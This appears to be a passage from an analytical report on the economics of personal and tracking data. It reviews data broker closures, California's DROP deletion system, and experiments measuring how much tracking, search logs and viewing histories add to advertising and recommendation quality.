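In June 2024 Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, told investors that the company would leave advertising. MarTech's *Oracle says goodbye to the adtech business* quotes her as saying that the business "had declined to about $300 million in revenue" in the fiscal year just ended. Oracle closed the business that autumn, and its clients went to competitors.

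The size and speed of the fall in revenue are less certain. Marketing Dive and Digiday both rely on a 2022 Business Insider story, but their accounts conflict. Marketing Dive says the business was reportedly making $2 billion a year in 2022 and growing slowly, while Digiday says the story reported that revenue had already dropped from $2 billion to $200 million. Digiday's version fits badly with Catz's statement, because revenue would have had to rise after 2022 to reach $300 million. Her figure is the only one that comes directly from Oracle. The $2 billion may also have included marketing software that Oracle acquired with other companies, such as the email business Responsys, in which case part of the fall is only a change in what was counted.

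Facebook stopped letting advertisers use brokers' categories in 2018, which cut Oracle off from one of the most valuable places to use its data. The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect the same year. A former employee told Digiday that BlueKai lost about 85% of its European revenue overnight. Oracle ended its third-party data services in Europe in 2020. If the business still had revenue of $2 billion in 2022, the main cause of its decline must have come later. Apple's restrictions on tracking, which began in 2021, and a 2022 class action over Oracle's data sales are closer in time, but neither seems large enough to remove 85% of revenue in two years. The decline more likely started earlier than the $2 billion figure suggests.

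The European law probably mattered more to Oracle than it would have to a small broker. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a small broker that would have been €20 million, but for Oracle in 2020 it was about $1.6 billion. Oracle's European data business could not plausibly have earned enough to justify much risk of a fine that large.

Former employees also blame Oracle's management. They told Digiday that Oracle reorganised the advertising sales teams three times in 2018, and that the founders of BlueKai, Moat and Grapeshot had all left by 2021. Their account is plausible, but people who lose their jobs in a closure are likely to remember the management as worse than it was. Good management also would not have restored access to Facebook.

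Low-quality data could explain why customers left so easily. An advertiser with a clearly profitable segment would have looked for other ways to use it when Facebook cut off access. But Neumann and colleagues didn't name the brokers they tested, so their results don't show whether BlueKai's or Datalogix's data was poor. Lost access and legal risk therefore seem the best-supported explanations, with poor integration making both harder to survive.

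None of them explains why Oracle gave up the last $300 million in advertising revenue. By 2024 Oracle was selling computing power to AI companies, and Catz announced the closure on a call that was mostly about that business. Any profit advertising still made was small by comparison. Morozov's account predicts this better than Zuboff's, since Oracle abandoned several useful kinds of data once another business paid more.

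### Sales and bankruptcies

Other brokers found buyers among their own customers. Interpublic, an advertising group, paid $2.3 billion for Acxiom's marketing business in 2018, and its French competitor Publicis bought the broker Epsilon for $4.4 billion the next year. Omnicom acquired Acxiom when it took over Interpublic in November 2025. An agency that owns a broker can sell the data as part of a larger service, so its clients may never see a separate price for the data. These sales show that large buyers still thought the data was valuable, although the prices also covered staff, software and contracts.

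Near Intelligence, which sold location records from phones, went bankrupt in December 2023, nine months after going public. Its board was investigating its executives for fraud at the time, so the failure is weak evidence about demand for location data.

National Public Data, a background-check company, went bankrupt in 2024 after hackers stole a file that they said contained 2.9 billion records, including Social Security numbers. One man ran the company from a home office, with revenue of a little over $1 million a year, so the size of its database was a poor guide to the size of the business. He could afford to keep so many records because storing them cost almost nothing, but he couldn't pay for the lawsuits that followed the theft.

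### California's deletion system

Until recently, people who wanted data brokers to delete their data had to write to each one. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* reports that few people did so in 2024. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to send a single request to all registered brokers through a state website, the Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP).

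According to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), the website converts a person's name, email address and other details into scrambled codes. Since 1 August, brokers have had to download these codes, compare them with codes for their own records, and delete any matches within 45 days. They must then keep checking for new requests. The law sets a fine of $200 a day for each request a broker fails to carry out. At the average price Neumann and colleagues found, advertisers would have to use a record for about 150,000 ads to earn the broker the equivalent of one day's fine, so a broker that expects to be caught has a strong financial reason to delete.

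By late November, more than 600,000 people were using the system, and brokers had made an average of more than 200 deletions for each of them (Smalley, 2026, *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*). That comes to over 120 million deletions. But about 98% of Californians hadn't requested deletion, and brokers can keep selling their records.

The count comes from the brokers, and independent audits don't begin until 2028. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a column published by a privacy company, points out that a broker can correctly report a record as deleted while keeping backup copies, data that the law exempts, and anything it collected from the person directly. In *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026), The Markup asked readers in June to help test whether brokers comply. Some brokers may also have little to delete, at least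 formally. In *Getting Ready to Use the DROP*, the law firm Kelley Drye expects that brokers which identify people only by their own advertising codes will often find no match.

The number of registered brokers rose over the same period. PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks* gives figures of over 540 in December 2025 and 575 in February 2026, and by October there were more than 660. The rise probably reflects enforcement more than growth, so it is weak evidence that the industry ignores rising costs. California has been fining brokers that fail to register, including $52,400 for Cybba, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, which gave companies that had been trading for years a new reason to sign up. The industry regards the system as a burden. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California’s Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases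 Grow* mentions a letter asking the regulator to limit enforcement in the first year.

Data brokers also still have customers. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) says that businesses routinely add third-party data to their own records. From January 2027, businesses will have to delete those data too when one of their own customers asks. The law lets them keep a list of people who have asked, so that they don't add the same people back with the next batch of purchased data.

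### Collecting and keeping

Oracle's case is good evidence that a company will stop collecting data when buyers stop paying enough. Oracle had the money to continue but chose to spend it on something else. The trade's earlier growth is consistent with finite but growing demand, because each new market, from catalogues to web ads, let brokers sell the same facts again. But demand depended on how good customers thought the data was, and the audit suggests they often overestimated it. Brokers could therefore keep collecting data well after more of it had stopped improving anyone's predictions.

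Data brokers are much slower to delete data than to stop buying it. In 2014 the FTC found that some of the nine brokers it studied kept all their data indefinitely, including details they had since updated. Some of this had a use beyond stockpiling, since old addresses can help detect fraud. The National Public Data case suggests a more general reason for keeping records: deleting one saves almost no money, and the broker might still sell it later. California's daily fine makes keeping a record more expensive than deleting it, but only if the person has requested deletion.

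## Experiments and price comparisons on the value of tracking data

Most of a data broker's customers can't tell whether its records are worth the fee. A large ad platform can find out more easily by not using one kind of data for some ads, chosen at random, and counting how many fewer customers those ads bring in. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) did this with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*.

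### The Meta experiment

Meta needs offsite data because people rarely buy things on Facebook. A shop that has installed the Meta pixel reports its sales to Meta, whose system learns from them what kinds of people buy. The system then spends the rest of the shop's ad budget on people who seem likely to buy. Without these reports, the closest event to a sale that Meta can observe is a click on the ad, and many people who click don't buy.

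The experiment ran for a week in autumn 2021. For each campaign, Meta took two random samples of the target audience, each with 5% of the people and 5% of the budget. In one sample the system aimed the ads at likely buyers, as usual, and in the other at likely clickers. Meta also withheld the ads from a tenth of the people in each sample, who instead saw the ad that came second in the auction. Comparing these people with the other nine-tenths shows how many purchases the ads caused. For example, if 3 in every 1,000 people who could see the ads bought something, compared with 2 in every 1,000 who couldn't, the ads caused one of every three purchases.

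With purchase data, the median campaign paid $38.16 for each customer it wouldn't otherwise have had, or about 26 customers per $1,000. Targeting clicks instead brought in 6.2 fewer customers per $1,000 at the median, which would raise the cost per customer by 31%, to $49.93. On the median weekly budget of $1,259, an advertiser would gain 25 customers instead of 33. About nine in ten campaigns would do worse without the purchase data. The rest would do better, possibly because a system that targets likely buyers spends some money on people who would have bought anyway. For purchases made six months later, the cost of an added customer was still about 37% higher with click targeting.

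The typical campaign recorded seven buyers among the people who could see its ads and none among those who couldn't, so no single campaign's result means much. Wernerfelt and colleagues pooled the campaigns and used a statistical method that pulls extreme results towards the rest. The unadjusted medians would give an increase of 55%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Small advertisers, those whose recent spending was below the median, lost 17.6 customers per $1,000 spent, compared with 3.8 for larger advertisers. But they also started with far more, about 81 per $1,000 compared with 13.5, so their cost per customer rose by a smaller percentage, 28% compared with 39%. Wernerfelt and colleagues prefer the absolute numbers, which probably matter more to a small shop that depends on online ads. The percentages suggest that the data improved the targeting of large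 advertisers' ads at least as much as that of small advertisers' ads.

Wernerfelt and colleagues published the study in the journal *Marketing Science* in 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Meta during the study, and one of them owned Meta stock. Meta could review the paper for confidential information but couldn't block publication over its findings. Meta stood to benefit from a high estimate, since Apple and several governments were restricting this kind of data. Random assignment makes the comparison hard to bias, so the choices about what to compare deserve more attention. The main results leave out the 63% of campaigns that were probably too small to reach the 50 sales a week that Meta recommends, although including them gave a similar percentage loss. The click-targeting system was a simplified version of Meta's own, and its costs were about 10% higher in a separate test. Correcting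 for this made little difference to the main result.

Another choice probably made the estimate too low. Meta changed the system's objective but didn't remove all offsite data. The click-targeting system could still use Meta's guesses about people's interests, which were based partly on their purchases elsewhere. Losing all offsite data might therefore cost advertisers more than 31%.

The experiment doesn't measure how much revenue Meta would lose. An advertiser that earns $45 from each new customer makes money when acquiring one costs $38.16 but loses money when it costs $49.93, so at the higher cost it would cut its bids or leave. An advertiser that earns $100 would probably stay, and might spend more to replace lost customers. Meta's loss depends on how many advertisers are in each position and whether other platforms could offer them anything better.

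### What websites lose without tracking

Researchers disagree much more about publishers, the websites and apps that sell advertising space. Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019), in *Online Tracking and Publishers’ Revenues*, examined millions of ads that one large media company sold in a week. After adjusting for differences between visitors, they found that the company earned only about 4% more from an ad when the visitor had a tracking cookie, a difference of 8 cents per thousand ads.

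Three months later, Google published a very different estimate. *Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue* (Ravichandran and Korula, 2019) describes an experiment in which Google turned off personalised ads for a small random group of users for 96 days. Among the 500 publishers that earned the most through Google's system, average revenue from these users fell by 52%, and the median publisher lost 64%. Both researchers worked at Google, which sells personalised ads.

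Johnson, Shriver and Du had also arrived at 52% by comparing ad prices for people who had opted out of behavioural advertising with prices for everyone else. Laub, Miller and Skiera (2023), in *The Economic Value of User-Tracking for Publishers*, note that only 0.23% of American ad impressions came from people who had opted out. People who choose to opt out may differ from others in ways that affect ad prices. Google avoided this problem by choosing users at random, but researchers using ordinary sales records have to correct for it.

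Laub and colleagues analysed 42 million ads on 111 European websites in April 2016. A thousand ads sold for an average of 69 cents when the visitor was trackable and 27 cents otherwise. The difference shrank as they compared more similar ads.

| What Laub and colleagues held constant | Price difference without tracking |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | −61% |
| Visitor's device, location and time of visit | −53% |
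| These, plus the website and the ad's position and format | −42% |
| All of these, plus the advertiser | −18% |

They prefer the last figure, which compares what the same advertiser pays for trackable and untrackable visitors. But some advertisers bid mainly on people they can track. If these advertisers pay well, the website also loses their bids when a visitor can't be tracked, and 18% is too low. Ravichandran and Korula similarly object to the 4% estimate, arguing that a study can go wrong by controlling for things that the cookie itself affects. On the other hand, if nobody could be tracked, these advertisers would have to bid on untracked visitors or give up this kind of advertising, so 42% could be too high.

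In a second study, of 218 million ads in 10,526 apps in autumn 2023, Laub and colleagues found an average loss of 23% in the EU. This makes 4% look unusually low, at least for an ordinary website or app.

Part of the explanation may be the kind of publisher. An advertiser can reach people interested in fashion by buying space in a fashion magazine, without knowing what else they read. Laub and colleagues suggest that the media company in the 4% study had similarly specialised websites, which in their own data lost less than general news sites. On dating sites, ads shown to untrackable visitors sold for about 20% more than ads shown to trackable ones, before any corrections. Narrow targeting can lower prices, as in the earlier example of the hikers and dancers.

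### Who keeps the gain

An advertiser may pay much more for a tracked visitor while the website receives little of the difference. In the study of Australian data brokers, the data and the services needed to use it more than doubled the price of a banner ad, and the extra money didn't go to the website. Marotta and colleagues raise the possibility that intermediaries keep most of what advertisers pay for tracking, but they had data only on the website's revenue, so they couldn't measure the intermediaries' share. EFF, a digital-rights group, nevertheless presents this possibility as the lesson of the paper.

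Fees also can't explain the gap between 4% and Google's 52%, because both figures measure what publishers received. Fees matter more for estimates based on what advertisers pay. Without tracking, advertisers no longer buy the services that depend on it, so their total cost can fall by more than publishers' income does.

EFF also points out that tracking can take money away from good websites. If a car maker can recognise the readers of an expensive motoring magazine, it can advertise to them later on a site where ad space is cheap. The cheap site earns more because of the tracking, and the magazine earns less. Comparing tracked with untracked visitors to the magazine wouldn't reveal this loss, because the option of reaching its readers elsewhere may already have lowered the price of ads shown to both groups.

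### When only some people lose tracking

Nearly all of these estimates come from markets in which most people remained trackable, and that can greatly exaggerate the loss. Suppose advertisers spend $1,000 to reach 1,000 people at $1 each. Ten become untrackable, and the price of reaching each of them falls to 50 cents. If budgets are fixed, advertisers spend the $5 they save on the other 990 people, whose price rises by about half a cent. Publishers' total revenue is unchanged, but a researcher who compares prices for the two sets of people finds a loss of about 50%.

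If all 1,000 people become untrackable, advertisers can't move their money to people they can still track, so publishers lose only what advertisers cut from their total spending. If advertisers cut spending by 10%, publishers lose 10%, even though every advertiser might be getting worse results. The cut could also be large, since advertisers might move their money to television or to platforms where people log in. Ravichandran and Korula say they didn't measure such effects.

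The tests of Google's plan to remove cookies from Chrome had the same limitation. According to PPC Land's *CMA reveals significant revenue decline in Privacy Sandbox testing results*, the UK regulator found that publishers earned about 30% less per ad without third-party cookies, even with Google's replacement tools. Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi, in *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?*, studied over 200 million ads from more than 5,000 publishers in the same trial. Kobayashi says in Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?* that the tools recovered only about 4% of the lost revenue. But slides by Johnson show that the group using the new tools made up only 0.75% of traffic, so advertisers could easily ignore it and ad companies had little reason to adapt their systems to it.

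In *Privacy Interventions and Publishers’ Revenues*, Kircher, Grossman and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which many more people could no longer be tracked and the industry had time to respond. From September 2020, Apple blocked third-party cookies in every iPhone browser. They compared iPhones with Android phones, using a random sample of 100,000 ads a month from before and after the change. Publishers' revenue per ad fell on iPhones but later recovered. Revenue per ad rose for a while on desktop computers, where most people could still be tracked. Many iPhone owners also use a computer, and advertisers had fewer other chances to reach them.

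Kircher and colleagues think revenue on iPhones recovered because ad companies found other ways to track people, although they didn't observe this directly. They measured revenue per ad, so they can't tell whether publishers sold fewer ads. The comparison with Android is also imperfect. Advertisers may have moved money from iPhones to Android phones, which would have raised Android prices and made the fall on iPhones look larger than it was and the rise on desktops look smaller. Even so, the temporary loss suggests the short experiments are a poor guide to what publishers would lose in the long run.

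### More data about the same person

All these comparisons are between having tracking data and not having it. A company that already tracks someone is instead deciding whether to collect more data about them or keep the records longer.

Laub and colleagues tried to separate the value of different kinds of tracking data. They found that most of the value came from the user ID, a number that lets an advertiser recognise the same browser again. With an ID, an advertiser can limit how often someone sees an ad and check whether that person later buys. Browsing history added little for most publishers. This suggests that much of the value of tracking comes from recognising people, which takes very little data.

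Miller and Skiera (2023), in *Economic consequences of online tracking restrictions*, followed 54,127 cookies on a European ad exchange for about two and a half years. They estimated whether the price advertisers paid to reach each cookie's owner rose or fell as the cookie aged and gathered more history. Prices rose significantly for about 13% of the cookies, fell significantly for 8%, and showed no significant change for about 80%. Prices may fall because advertisers have learned that someone clicks on ads but never buys.

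The cookies that gained value were worth about four times as much as the average one. Miller and Skiera calculated how much value would be lost if every cookie expired after a set time and the same person then received a new one. A two-year limit would reduce the cookies' total value by 5.4%, a one-year limit by 8.5%, and a 30-day limit by 14%. One reason the losses are small is that users had deleted 72% of the cookies within a year anyway.

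These results don't show that history is worthless. Half of the cookies were active on eight days or fewer, so in many cases Miller and Skiera had too little data to detect a change. They also count the full price of a cookie's ads as its value, including what advertisers would have paid without tracking. If tracking adds only about 18% to the price of an ad, as Laub and colleagues estimate, a loss of 8.5% would be a large part of what tracking is worth. Because Miller and Skiera assume that each cookie's price changes by the same amount every day, their calculation can't show whether the gain from older records eventually levels off.

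Mosaffa and Rafieian (2026) give clearer evidence of that in *The Privacy–Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization*, which uses 2015 records from the largest mobile ad network in an Asian country. The network chose ads by a weighted lottery, so an ad with twice the score of another was twice as likely to appear. This randomness let them estimate how many clicks the network would have received if it had chosen ads differently.

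Choosing ads only by context, such as the app and the time of day, would have raised clicks by 20% over the network's actual results. Adding people's exact location would have raised the gain to 29%, adding their past views and clicks instead would have raised it to 30%, and adding both would have raised it to 41%. On average, location was still useful to a network that already had behavioural data.

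The average combines very different results for new and established users. For someone who had seen only one or two ads, location provided most of the value. It remained valuable up to about 25 ads, and over part of that range it was worth more combined with behaviour than alone. After that it added little, because the network had already learned from the person's clicks most of what it could infer from their neighbourhood. The apps showed a new ad every minute, so a user could reach this point in less than half an hour.

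Location was a new kind of data for the network, but it lost most of its value once there was enough behavioural data. This is partial evidence against Zuboff's argument that companies can always replace an exhausted kind of data with a new one. However, a real network always has some new users, and people who delete their cookies or change phones can look new again. Location data could therefore remain useful to the network without a long location history for each person.

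Mosaffa and Rafieian measured clicks, not revenue, and considered only ten ads, so a network with thousands of advertisers might find more uses for location. They also found that forecasting accuracy was a poor guide to the data's value. Given one clicked ad and one unclicked ad, the behavioural model scored the clicked ad higher 80.9% of the time. Adding location raised this only to 81.2% but noticeably increased clicks. A small improvement in forecasts can increase clicks if it changes which ad comes first.

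### Large losses and small gains

The Meta experiment measured something close to the total value of purchase data, and the value of additional data could be much smaller. Suppose a shoe shop's cost per new customer falls from $50 to $40 with its first 50 reported sales, to $39 with the next 50, and to $38.50 with the 50 after that. Removing all 150 reports would raise the cost by 30%, about as much as in the experiment, but another 50 reports might save only 25 cents. Wernerfelt and colleagues compared costs with and without the data, and their result would be much the same whether or not more data would lower costs further.

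A small gain can still justify collecting more data, because the data often cost very little. The shop gives Meta its sales reports for free. Miller and Skiera's 8.5% loss would be about €900 million a year across all cookie-based display advertising in Europe, which is probably far more than it costs to store the old records. They call this an upper limit because advertisers might spend the money on other ads. But even a tenth of that amount would give the industry a reason to keep records for more than a year.

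Some of one platform's gain may also come at another's expense, as in the contests described earlier, and both could end up paying for data that leave their revenue unchanged. Advertisers would benefit from the better targeting, although one shoe shop's extra customer might otherwise have bought from another shop.

Wernerfelt and colleagues considered one advertiser giving up purchase data while all the others kept theirs, so they can't say how much of the benefit would disappear if everyone gave it up. Desktop prices rose temporarily after Apple's change, which suggests that at least some money moves to wherever tracking is still possible. Estimates from cases where only some tracking is lost may therefore exaggerate how much tracking adds to advertising as a whole. They are more relevant to a platform deciding whether to stop tracking on its own, because its advertisers could take their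 money to a competitor that still tracks.

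## Measurements of prediction quality as data grow

Most of the tracking experiments compared having a kind of data with not having it. Search engines allow a finer measurement, because they answer the same query many times and record which results people click. Researchers can compare the results for one query after ten, a hundred and ten thousand searches. Most of this research covers ordinary results rather than ads, but a search engine improves both by predicting what people will click.

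### New queries on Bing

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal logs of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. It follows a random sample of 43,991 search terms for a year, each of which had no record in Bing for the year before. It measures quality by how often people clicked the top result.

They chose new queries because common queries are often easy ones. People who type "facebook.com" nearly always click the first result, and would even if Bing had little data. Comparing that query with a rare and difficult one would make data look more useful than they are. Comparing each query only with its own past avoids this mistake, but the people searching can change over a query's life. When a news story breaks, the first people to search for it may click often, while later ones may only want a date shown on the results page. Clicks would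 then fall even if Bing's results were improving.

Allcott and colleagues therefore counted only the changes in clicks that came from changes in ranking. For each search, they replaced the actual click rate with the rate they would expect from the page that Bing had put first. Quality rises on this measure only when Bing moves a page that people like better to the top. They then fitted the formula

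$$r=\alpha+\beta\,\frac{n^{1-\theta}-1}{1-\theta}$$

Here r is the click rate, n is the number of earlier searches for the query, β measures how much data matter, and θ measures how fast the returns shrink. Every search adds the same amount if θ is 0, and the curve is logarithmic if θ is 1. The estimate of θ was 0.95, with a standard error of 0.03, so the curve is very close to logarithmic.

With their estimate of β, each doubling of the number of searches adds roughly half a percentage point to the click rate. A query with 100 past searches needs another 100 to gain that much, while a query with 10,000 needs about another 10,000. Bing's curve was still rising at 10,000 searches, but by then a single extra search added very little to the click rate. Allcott and colleagues predict that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

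If revenue rose in proportion to these clicks, which is doubtful, each doubling of the data would add about 2% to revenue. That would be a lot of money for a large search engine, but a firm whose revenue grows logarithmically with data still stops at a finite amount of data.

The estimate depends on strong assumptions, and Allcott and colleagues call it more speculative than the rest of their work. They assume that more data about a query affect clicks only by changing the results and their order. They also extrapolate to very popular queries, because new queries rarely become that popular. Their main estimate ignores what Bing learns about one query from another, although a version that includes this gave similar numbers. They measured only the benefit of query and click records, not other advantages of size, such as being able to afford a better index of the web.

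They also tested how much users care about quality in an experiment with 2,354 people. They paid some Google users $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks, and for part of this group, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results. These users rated Bing's results as worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The true fall could be anywhere from zero to 9 points.

Allcott and colleagues combine the two findings to predict that giving Bing all of Google's click data would leave Google's share of American desktop searches unchanged at 88.9%. Most Google users would never notice that Bing had improved. Even if everyone knew how good Bing was and could switch without effort, the data would shift market share by less than half a percentage point. The feedback loop between users and data that Hagiu and Wright described is therefore weak here. Allcott and colleagues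 estimate that it increases the effect of other changes on market share by only about 1%.

The prediction about market share reflects users' habits as much as the value of data. If users hardly respond to quality, Google has less reason to collect data to improve its non-ad search results. Allcott and colleagues cite internal Google experiments, described in a 2024 court ruling, which suggest that Google could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue. Google still has a reason to collect data for ads, because a better forecast of ad clicks can raise revenue without attracting new users.

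### Common and rare queries

Whether a search engine has enough data depends on the query. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that Cliqz, a small German search engine, ran for the researchers. In April 2020, Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and reduced its records of past clicks in steps, from 100% to 0.1%. People who didn't know which search engine had produced each list of results then rated the lists for 493 queries on a seven-point scale.

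The ratings for common queries stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data, but those for rare queries were still rising when it used all of it. The rare queries, which Cliqz's users typed about once a week, together made up 74% of searches. The raters also judged Cliqz about as good as Google on common queries and much worse on rare ones. This fits the idea that Cliqz lacked data, although Google's algorithm may just handle rare queries better.

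The flat curve for common queries may not contradict the Bing study, which found gains up to 10,000 searches. A half-point rise in clicks would probably be too small to show up in ratings of a few hundred queries, so Cliqz's results for common queries may still have been improving slightly with more data.

Klein and colleagues think their results understate the value of data, partly because Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller data sets. But the way Cliqz simulated smaller data sets probably made the curve for rare queries look steeper near 100% than it really was. To simulate having 90% of its data, Cliqz multiplied the number of past clicks on each link by 0.9 and rounded down, so a link with a single past click dropped to zero. A search engine with 90% as many users would usually still have recorded that click.

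A larger search engine sees many of these rare queries often enough to learn from them. On Bing, queries with fewer than 100 searches in a year accounted for about 39% of searches. The two studies define "rare" differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, as a company grows, a smaller share of its traffic should come from queries where more data help a lot. It won't run out of such queries, because people keep typing new ones.

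### Longer search histories

A search engine can also get more data by keeping its records longer. Under pressure from European regulators, Yahoo cut the time it kept identifiable search logs from 13 months to three in December 2008, and Bing cut its limit from 18 months to six in January 2010. In *Search Engines and Data Retention*, Chiou and Tucker (2017) examined whether the two companies' search results got worse. They measured how often British users went from a search engine to another search page, which users should do more if the results were worse, and compared each company with the search engines that hadn't changed their rules.

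They found no significant increase in repeat searches after either cut, and no significant decrease when Yahoo went back in 2011 to keeping logs for 18 months. Over the shortest period they examined, the estimate for Bing is fairly precise and rules out an increase of more than about 3% of the average. The estimate for Yahoo over the same period is much less precise and is compatible with an increase of about a quarter of the average.

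The companies also mainly removed identifying details, such as IP addresses, rather than deleting the searches. Bing could still have counted how many people clicked each result for "pizza delivery" two years earlier, but it would have had more trouble telling which old searches came from the same person. Chiou and Tucker therefore tested the value of long personal histories more than that of having many searches.

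Yahoo may have had a different use for those histories. In 2011 it said it needed more data on users' behaviour to personalise its news pages and shopping recommendations. Repeat searches would not show whether the longer histories improved either.

Using Yahoo's search data, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) show in *Complementarities in learning from data* that an algorithm learns more efficiently from different people's searches when it has longer histories of individual users. An earlier version, *The Effect of Big Data on Recommendation Quality* (Schäfer, Sapi and Lorincz, 2018), reports that personal information makes learning much faster. One plausible explanation is that a user's history makes each click easier to interpret. If someone who has been reading car reviews searches for "jaguar" and clicks a dealer's website, the search engine can treat the click as evidence of what car buyers want,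 rather than what people interested in wildlife want.

The two findings can both be true. Yahoo still had three months of identifiable searches after its cut, and those may have provided most of the benefit. History may also matter most for new queries, but Chiou and Tucker measured searches of every kind.

The studies roughly agree on how much the click rate rises with the number of searches. Allcott and colleagues put the increase from one search to 5,000 at 6.1 percentage points in their own estimates and at 3 to 5 points in Schäfer and Sapi's data.

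### Suggestions from a larger rival

Companies can also pay for results produced from another company's data. When a large Chinese technology company added search to its mobile app, it paid a leading rival search engine a fee per request for some of the suggestions shown as users typed their queries. For *Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen (2024) worked with the company to remove the rival's suggestions for about half of 2.4 million users, chosen at random, for 108 days in 2021.

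Users without the rival's suggestions clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often. The loss was 8% to 9% in the first three weeks, but it shrank to around 4% by the last few weeks as the company accumulated its own records of each query. Lei and colleagues conclude that relying on the rival had slowed the growth of the company's own data, and that a short experiment would have overstated the value of the rival's suggestions by a factor of about two.

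The effect on search results was smaller. Lei and colleagues estimate that a 10% fall in clicks on suggestions reduces clicks on the top search result by 1.85%, so the average fall of 4.6% would reduce them by about 0.85%.

The company received the rival's finished suggestions but not the records behind them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rival's data from that of its algorithm. But the results do imply that, if the company values each click equally, the most it should pay for the suggestions halves within four months after it starts relying on its own records.

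### Sales forecasts and film recommendations

Bajari and colleagues (2019) used Amazon's own data to study forecasts of how much of each product the company would sell. According to Klein and colleagues' summary, the forecasts became more accurate as Amazon's records covered more time, but with diminishing returns. Adding more products hardly helped. This makes sense if Amazon can predict an umbrella's sales mostly from how that umbrella sold last autumn, since sales data on a thousand kettles would then add little.

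Netflix predicts what each subscriber will want to watch. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a model to the choices of two million American users among about 7,000 titles. They checked it against an experiment that randomly changed which kinds of titles Netflix recommended, and it predicted fairly well how people would switch between titles. They then used it to estimate how much less people would watch if Netflix chose recommendations in simpler ways.

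If Netflix recommended the most popular titles to everyone, viewing would fall by 12%. If it used matrix factorisation, a method it had used about ten years earlier to infer each person's tastes from patterns in who watched what, viewing would fall by only 4%. The older method therefore provided about two-thirds of the gain from personalisation. A newer system provided the rest, which suggests that a company can get more out of viewing records by improving its model. However, the newer system may also use information that the older one ignored, so better methods may not account for the full 4%.

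Like the Meta experiment's result, the 12% is a total value, so it doesn't show how much Netflix would gain from another month of viewing history. It also measures viewing, and subscribers don't pay more when they watch more. But Zielnicki and colleagues say that viewing is strongly correlated with whether people keep subscribing, so Netflix has a financial reason to increase viewing.

### Who supplied the data

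Nearly all of these studies depended on records from a company with an interest in the subject.

| Study | Source of the data | Funding and other ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allcott and colleagues | Microsoft, for the Bing logs | The Sloan Foundation was among the funders. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had been a litigation consultant for Google |
| Klein and colleagues | Cliqz | Germany's finance ministry |
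| Chiou and Tucker | Experian Hitwise, a web-traffic company | No funding for this study, but Google had funded other research by Tucker |
| Schäfer and Sapi | Yahoo's search data | Sapi worked at the European Commission, which has fined Google |
| Lei and colleagues | The Chinese company | The company's search team took part in the research |
| Zielnicki and colleagues | Netflix | Five of the six researchers worked at Netflix and had a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor |

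These interests don't explain the results very well. A large estimate of the value of Google's data would have helped Microsoft by strengthening the case for making Google share them, but the Bing study produced a small estimate. Cliqz had a similar interest, and its experiment did find that a small search engine needs more data, but only for rare queries. Cliqz announced soon afterwards that it was closing.

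### From one kind of data to another

When a company has already gained most of what it can from one kind of data, another kind can become the better investment. Suppose an ad platform loses $100 million a year because it misjudges what most people want, and another $100 million because it misjudges how each person differs from the rest. Doubling its number of users halves the first loss, and doubling the history it keeps on each user halves the second. Each doubling costs $10 million a year. After three doublings of users, a fourth would save only $6.25 million a year, less than it costs, while the first doubling of history would save $50 million.

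The platform should therefore stop adding users and start keeping longer histories. It would stop extending those after three doublings as well, even though the example keeps the cost of a doubling constant. In practice, the second million users usually cost more to attract than the first few thousand. The company's demand for data could still look unlimited from outside, because it would begin a new kind of collection as soon as it finished the last.

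If Schäfer and Sapi are right that longer histories help an algorithm learn from other users, the platform might then start adding users again. A fourth doubling of users could save $12 million instead of $6.25 million, which would make it worth buying after all. Companies that look at the return on one kind of data at a time could miss this and stop acquiring data too early.

A new kind of data would start the process again if it corrected errors that the others couldn't, which is the best case for Zuboff's argument about scope. But different kinds of data often contain much of the same information. In Mosaffa and Rafieian's study of mobile ads, location added little once the network had seen enough of a person's clicks. The Chinese company's own search records similarly replaced part of what it had been getting from its rival. When kinds of data overlap, each new one has a smaller loss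 left to reduce, so the company has less reason to pay for it.

Fresh data are different because a company can't finish collecting them. Chiou and Tucker cite a Google figure that 20% of each day's searches did not appear in the previous 90 days. A search engine therefore needs a steady supply of new records, like the firms in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, rather than an ever-larger archive. Chiou and Tucker suggest that shorter retention may have done so little harm because recent information is important. None of these studies varied the age of the data while holding the amount constant, so it isn't clear how quickly the gains from fresher data shrink.

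### The Google search case

In August 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Judge Amit Mehta found that more users give Google more data, which helps it improve its results and stay ahead of its rivals. This finding seems to conflict with the small gain that Allcott and colleagues predict for Bing.

This is partly because the court considered the whole difference in scale between Google and its rivals, not the value of one more search. If quality rises logarithmically with data, Google can gain almost nothing from another thousand searches for a common query, while a new competitor with only a few searches would gain a great deal. Bing is also a much larger rival than Cliqz was, so the Bing study could easily understate how much Google's data would help a start-up, especially on rare queries.

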